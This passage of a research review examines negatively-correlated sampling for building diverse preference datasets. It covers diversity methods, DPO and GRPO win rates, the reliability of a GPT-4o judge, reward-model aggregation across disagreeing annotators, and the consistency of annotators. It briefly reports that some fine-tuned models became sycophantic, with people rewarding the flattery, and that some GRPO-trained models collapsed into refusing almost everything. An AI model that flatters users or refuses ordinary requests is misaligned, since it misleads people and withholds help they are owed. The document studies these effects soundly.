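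Enumeration and iteration both gave more varied wording and calculations than independent draws with all five models. For Qwen3-8B, the share of distinct calculation steps rose from 35 percent to 64 percent with enumeration and 80 percent with iteration, while accuracy stayed at 90 or 91 percent. But accuracy sometimes fell much more. Iteration cut the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 94 to 73 percent, though Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the losses to answers their software failed to read. Lower accuracy could be a problem for preference data, because if the unusual candidates are also worse, people will reject them for that reason.

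In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for several responses and the probability of each. On creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one response at a time. They argue that a tuned model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives something close to the spread it learned from its original training text.

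NC sampling has a different goal. If only 4 percent of the replies in the original spread were spiritual, a faithful sample of four would usually contain none. Verbalized Sampling has a variant that asks only for responses with probability below 0.10, which comes closer to what a preference dataset needs.

The same paper describes a problem that varied candidates can't fix. Raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful across 6,874 pairs of responses they had marked as equally correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people like what is familiar. If so, some annotators may pass over a reply that fits their values because the default response sounds more like what they expect from a chatbot.

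One-pass prompting also has limits. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked tuned models for several stories in a shared context, with an instruction to vary them. The stories differed more in features such as setting and genre, but still less than stories from the same models before tuning. Community Alignment used only one model, and using several may help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, had 18 models list as many answers as possible to each question. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised a combined score for quality and variety from 23.8 to 33.0 percent on one set of everyday requests.

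One sampler actually uses a DPP. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes how it first draws a large pool of independent responses and turns each into an embedding. It then picks a subset of fixed size, with a probability that depends on the quality of the responses and how far apart their embeddings point. For two responses with quality scores $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ and an embedding similarity of $s$, the formula reduces to

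$$P(\{1,2\}) \propto \kappa_1 \kappa_2 (1 - s^2)$$

Two identical responses have $s = 1$ and can never appear together. At a similarity of 0.9, the last factor is 0.19, and at 0.5 it is 0.75. The sampling method enforces this repulsion directly, whereas prompting for variety depends on the model following the instruction. On open-ended text, the version that searches for the single best subset increased variety with almost no loss of quality.

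The sampler can't return anything that the pool lacks. In a test on ambiguous database questions, the pools contained at most 42 percent of the correct interpretations on average. Coverage is better in theory for the values case, where traditional replies make up 4 percent of draws and a pool of 400 would hold about 16 of them. But each candidate set would then require generating 400 responses, and the sampler will choose a traditional reply only if the embedding captures the difference. Two replies about grief, one mentioning faith and one not, might have nearly the same embedding.

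Some alternatives don't ask the model for variety. *CommunityBench* (2026) takes its options from Reddit comments, so people wrote the differing views, and it rejects any candidate whose similarity to another is 0.8 or more. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in a mix of languages broadens the values in its output. This fits the drift towards traditional and survival values that Nickel and colleagues saw in Hindi, and they suggest translating such replies back as another source of candidates.

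### What the prompt leaves to the model

The instruction to represent "diverse values" leaves those values unspecified. For their survey, Zhang and colleagues also had Llama write four responses at once, but they named the value dimension. Naming a dimension ensures that the candidates differ on it, but requires researchers to know beforehand what people disagree about. Leaving it open might reveal disagreements nobody thought of, although which ones appear then depends on a single model. Community Alignment used the same model for every annotator in all five countries.

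Negatively-correlated sampling may also produce caricatures. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds more like a character in a role-play than like advice. The later prompt rules out such openings, but a reply without one can still be a stereotype. A religious annotator might then choose the secular reply because the religious one was clumsy, and the dataset would record a secular preference.

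Some evidence suggests that models understate how much the people they are told to imitate differ from one another. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared models prompted to answer survey questions as members of a group with models fine-tuned for that group. Across ten groups, such as liberals, Germans and women, the prompted models gave the same answer every time on about 10 questions on average, compared with 2 or 3 for the fine-tuned models. The comparison with NC sampling is loose, because NC sampling prompts for values rather than groups, but both rely on a model's ability to write convincingly from a point of view other than its usual one.

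Coverage can't detect this problem because GPT-4o counts a crude traditional reply the same as a good one. A better check would be to ask people with traditional values whether they would want to hear the traditional replies.

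## What the method changed in training, and what follows for RLHF

Wider coverage is useful only if models learn more from it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues split PRISM's opening prompts into 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They then made three versions of the dataset, each with different candidates:

- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four responses independently at a temperature of one.
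- PRISM's 21 models supplied the original responses, also at a temperature of one. These are the chatbots that PRISM's participants used in 2023, not the 21 newer models in the researchers' own survey.
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four responses in one pass, with NC sampling.

For each value, such as traditional, the GPT-4o judge compared the candidates two at a time, and the response that did best became the chosen one. The researchers used these labels to tune two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, by prompt steering, SFT, DPO and GRPO. The judge then compared each tuned model's answers to the test prompts with the original model's. These are some of the DPO win rates, where 0.5 means no change:

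| Target value | Llama model | One model, temperature sampling | 21 models, temperature sampling | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.812 |
| Self-expression | 8B | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.958 |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 0.510 | 0.519 | 0.640 |
| Survival | 70B | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.852 |

Four values, four methods and two models give 32 such comparisons. NC sampling beat temperature sampling from one model in all 32, and temperature sampling from 21 models in 31. The gains also appear for self-expression and secular-rational values, which ordinary candidates already express. A set of four secular replies doesn't teach a model to be more secular, because training requires a less secular reply to compare them with.

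The standard errors suggest that the ordinary candidates changed little. The judge can call a tie. If a tie counts as half a win and each test prompt supplies one comparison, the standard error of 0.005 on the first row's 0.489 implies that about 94 percent of comparisons were ties. The same calculation for the 0.812 next to it gives roughly 63 percent wins, 37 percent ties and almost no losses.

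Ties in the training data probably explain much of this. When several candidates tied for first, the researchers picked one arbitrarily. If all four replies to a grieving user are equally secular, DPO then raises the probability of one relative to the other three, though the choice had nothing to do with values.

GRPO can run into the same problem during training. If the model's four responses to a prompt all get the same score, none is above average, so GRPO has no response to reinforce. The original models write traditional replies so rarely that most groups of four would contain none. The researchers ran SFT first, and SFT on NC candidates had already made the target value more common before GRPO began. Some of GRPO's success with NC data may therefore come from the earlier SFT.

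### Checking the summary claims

Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuning results as a jump from near chance to around 70–90 percent. That is roughly right for most results, but the full range with NC data is 0.546 to 0.958, and 7 of the 24 fine-tuned models fall below 0.70. Five of those seven were trained towards secular-rational values. The original Llama models were already secular on most prompts, so training had less room to shift them in that direction.

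"Near chance" also slightly understates the older methods' results. With candidates from 21 models, every model fine-tuned towards survival values reached at least 0.60. Those candidates contained some useful variety, though much less than the negatively-correlated (NC) sets.

NC sampling did worse in one case, although the researchers also describe the gains as Pareto improvements, meaning that nothing got worse. When they steered the 8B model towards survival values with example prompts, the win rate was 0.428 with NC candidates and 0.494 with candidates from 21 models. Both are below 0.5, so the examples of survival-minded answers made the model slightly less survival-minded. Prompt steering worked very well for self-expression (0.770 and 0.862 with NC data) and poorly for most other values, so even with NC sampling, prompting with ten examples isn't a dependable substitute for training.

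The GRPO comparison has a more serious flaw. GRPO penalizes a model for drifting from the starting model, and the researchers set the strength of this penalty separately for each case. The penalty was often weaker with NC data, so those models could change more freely. The researchers varied it because models trained on temperature-sampled data with a weak penalty tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything.

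The penalties for one-model temperature sampling and NC sampling were the same in four of the eight GRPO settings, and NC sampling won all four:

| Target value | Llama model | Penalty | One model, temperature sampling | One model, NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.827 |
| Traditional | 70B | 0.05 | 0.616 | 0.794 |
| Self-expression | 70B | 0.4 | 0.433 | 0.637 |
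| Secular-rational | 70B | 0.4 | 0.486 | 0.546 |

The unequal penalties therefore can't explain the whole advantage, although they may inflate it elsewhere. DPO is a cleaner test because its penalty was the same for every type of candidate.

The claim that one model with NC sampling beats 21 models needs more caution. PRISM limited responses to 256 tokens. When the researchers tested models tuned on those responses, they gave both the tuned and original models PRISM's system prompt and the same limit. In the other tests, models could write up to 4,096 tokens. Short answers may leave less room to express a value, so some of the gap could come from the format. The 21 models were also from 2023. The comparison between two sets of candidates from the same Llama model is better evidence for the method.

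### What the judge can establish

The researchers compared the judge's labels with their own on 120 pairs of responses, 40 from each dataset. They gave the judge half a point when either the judge or the researchers, but not both, called a tie. Agreement was 85.8 percent on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension and 78.3 percent on the survival versus self-expression dimension.

The experiment depends heavily on its judge, GPT-4o, which has an error rate of around one in five. Zhang and colleagues reply that GPT-4o both labeled the training data and scored the results, so a model should be able to learn whatever GPT-4o means by "traditional" from the labels. The model mostly failed to learn it from temperature-sampled candidates but did learn it from NC candidates.

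This is a good defense of the claim that candidates affect what a model can learn, but a weaker one of the claim that the models learned human values. If GPT-4o applies a crude definition of tradition, a model gets a high win rate by matching it. The win rate also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a reply to a grieving user that mentions faith in every sentence might score very well.

The researchers call their positive result "comparatively weaker" than the negative one. They would have liked to show that NC sampling helps with many kinds of preferences, and they expect later work with Community Alignment to provide the most meaningful validation.

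### One reward for people who disagree

Classic RLHF would replace the judge with a reward model fitted to human choices, which is harder. The judge was unusually easy to learn from because it chose according to a single value each time. Real annotators want different things, but a standard reward model gives each response one score for everyone.

Take the earlier example of taste for spirituality, and suppose that 60 percent of annotators have $\beta = 2$ and 40 percent have $\beta = -2$. NC sampling works perfectly, so everyone sees one spiritual reply and one secular reply. The share of all choices that go to the spiritual reply is

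$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.119 \approx 0.576$$

The pooled record is therefore about 58 to 42. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this with a reward gap of $\ln(0.576/0.424) \approx 0.31$ in favor of the spiritual reply. The real gaps were 2 for one group and −2 for the other, so the fitted gap matches neither group, and the reward model favors the majority's reply for every user.

How much this changes the chatbot depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rearranging DPO's formula for the reward shows that ideal training multiplies the odds of a spiritual reply by $e^{0.31/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If we treat all spiritual replies as one reply and all secular replies as another, a starting share of 4 percent spiritual replies rises to about 47 percent at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 95 percent at $\lambda = 0.05$. Developers choose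 $\lambda$ mainly to keep training stable, but here it also determines how often the chatbot gives spiritual replies.

In this example, people who want secular replies were well served before training, and better data could leave them worse off. If all the candidate replies had been secular, the reward model would have had no data on people's preferences about spirituality, and the chatbot would have stayed mostly secular. NC sampling makes the disagreement visible in the data, but ordinary RLHF then trains the chatbot toward the majority's preference.

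### What developers would have to add

Zhang and colleagues present NC sampling as a first step for methods that handle disagreement, and they name several kinds. In the example above, these would work roughly as follows:

- Personal methods estimate each user's own $\beta$ and give that user the kind of reply they prefer.
- Group methods adapt the model to a community, which helps if its members mostly agree.
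- Distributional methods try to match the spread of preferences, so that the model might give spiritual replies about 60 percent of the time.
- Social-choice methods pick an explicit rule for combining preferences, for instance one that protects whichever group is worst off.

A single reply could also offer both perspectives. Having better candidates guarantees none of these. A distributional model could match the population exactly and still give many individuals the wrong reply, because it has no information about who is asking.

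In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personal methods with real people. They invited 530 of PRISM's participants back two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from each participant's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to an ordinary Llama model and to one given a description of the user in its prompt, but the personal model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

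This is discouraging for personalization, although it doesn't test NC sampling. Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM's original responses, which may have been too similar to reveal what each person wanted. Most people may also want much the same thing from a chatbot. Repeating the study with NC candidates would help distinguish these explanations. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, and people rewarded this in the short term, so a model that fits someone's choices more closely isn't always better for them.

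Zhang, Nickel and their colleagues write that they are not recommending steering towards "any and all preferences" as the end goal, and they mention personalization within bounds. They also don't advocate releasing models tuned for a single IW value, like those in their experiments. NC sampling doesn't determine where the bounds should be, so developers still have to decide which disagreements a chatbot should accommodate.

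### Later studies that used Community Alignment

Other researchers have since trained models on Community Alignment, and their work gives some idea of what people's choices among NC candidates are useful for. None of the three studies below isolates the effect of NC sampling, because none compares it with temperature sampling for the same prompts and annotators.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) is the study closest to classic RLHF. The researchers fitted reward models to people's choices in PRISM and in the balanced English part of Community Alignment, using one shared reward as in the example above. They trained 25 times on different subsets of annotators and measured how much better the reward model predicted a choice when that choice was in its training data.

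When trained on PRISM, the reward model was influenced most by which chatbot had written each response, because it learned the chatbots' writing styles and used them as a shortcut. This can't happen with Community Alignment, where one Llama model wrote all the responses. That advantage comes from using a single model and is separate from the case for NC sampling.

However, Verhoeven and colleagues had trouble finding features that separated the easy choices in Community Alignment from the hard ones. They suggest that the differences between responses are "more subtle" when they all come from one model. NC sampling is meant to make differences obvious, so this is weak evidence that four responses expressing different values may still be hard for a reward model to distinguish.

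They also found that the reward model was much worse at predicting new choices by people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators came from a second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran to reach groups that the first had missed. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain the result. Recruiting a wider range of people evidently doesn't ensure that a reward model will predict their choices well.

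Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, compared Community Alignment with their own dataset, which they generated from answers to an international values survey. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately for each country with DPO and measured how close its answers came to the country's profile on nine cultural dimensions. Training on Community Alignment brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. Training on their own data cut the error for India by 27.7 percent.

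Community Alignment wasn't built for this test, so the result is less disappointing than it looks. The target was each country's average, but most of the disagreement in the survey behind NC sampling was within countries. Annotators also chose the replies they liked themselves, which may not be typical of their country.

Another result from Agarwal and colleagues matters more for RLHF. The models they tuned with DPO on their own data for different countries ended up much alike, varying only about 18 percent as much as the real country profiles. With SFT, the figure was 30 percent. The data contained clear differences between countries, so training can reduce disagreement even after the dataset has captured it.

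Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, changed DPO to allow for preferences of different strengths. Standard DPO uses one fixed $\beta$ for all comparisons, while theirs draws $\beta$ from a distribution that it learns during training. They tested two versions on the English part of Community Alignment, measuring how often each tuned model beat one with only SFT:

| Model | Standard DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
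|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |

Both versions of the method helped Pythia, though it still lost to the SFT model more often than not, and neither clearly helped Llama. The method also can't represent the disagreement over spirituality. Both distributions allow only positive values of $\beta$, so people can differ in how strongly they prefer the better reply but not in which reply is better. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method might give less weight to people who hardly care, but it would still average the two groups that disagree.

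To test NC sampling directly, researchers could randomly give annotators either NC-sampled or temperature-sampled candidates for the same prompts. They would then fit a reward model to each set of choices, train a chatbot with each reward model, and ask new people to rate the chatbots.

### Whether the choices are stable preferences

All of this assumes that a choice reflects something lasting about the person who made it, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often doesn't. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

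Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of such exchanges, or 20 percent, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

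This is a problem for methods that try to learn individual tastes. In the earlier example, 60 percent of annotators always leaned towards spiritual replies and 40 percent always leaned away. If instead every annotator had $\beta = 2$ on 60 percent of occasions and $\beta = -2$ on the rest, the pooled record would still be 58 to 42. A personal model would then fit people's passing moods. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only with repeated choices by the same people.

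More data won't necessarily cancel out annotators' inconsistency. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

The objection is weaker against NC sampling than against PRISM, for two reasons. PRISM's participants scored replies on a slider, and someone who uses the slider differently on two days may still rank the replies in the same order. Many of the worst inconsistencies also involved replies like "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which give people little basis for a preference. When candidates differ in values, people with stable preferences at least have a reason to choose one over another.

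But varied candidates could also make matters worse. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should mention faith has to choose anyway, and their pick may depend on which reply came first or sounded warmer. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test Community Alignment, so we don't know how often this happens there. The dataset should make it possible to find out, since most annotators made dozens of comparisons. If people who choose a traditional reply to one prompt tend to do so on others, their choices probably reflect real values. If they don't, a personal reward model would have little to learn from them, however varied the candidates are.
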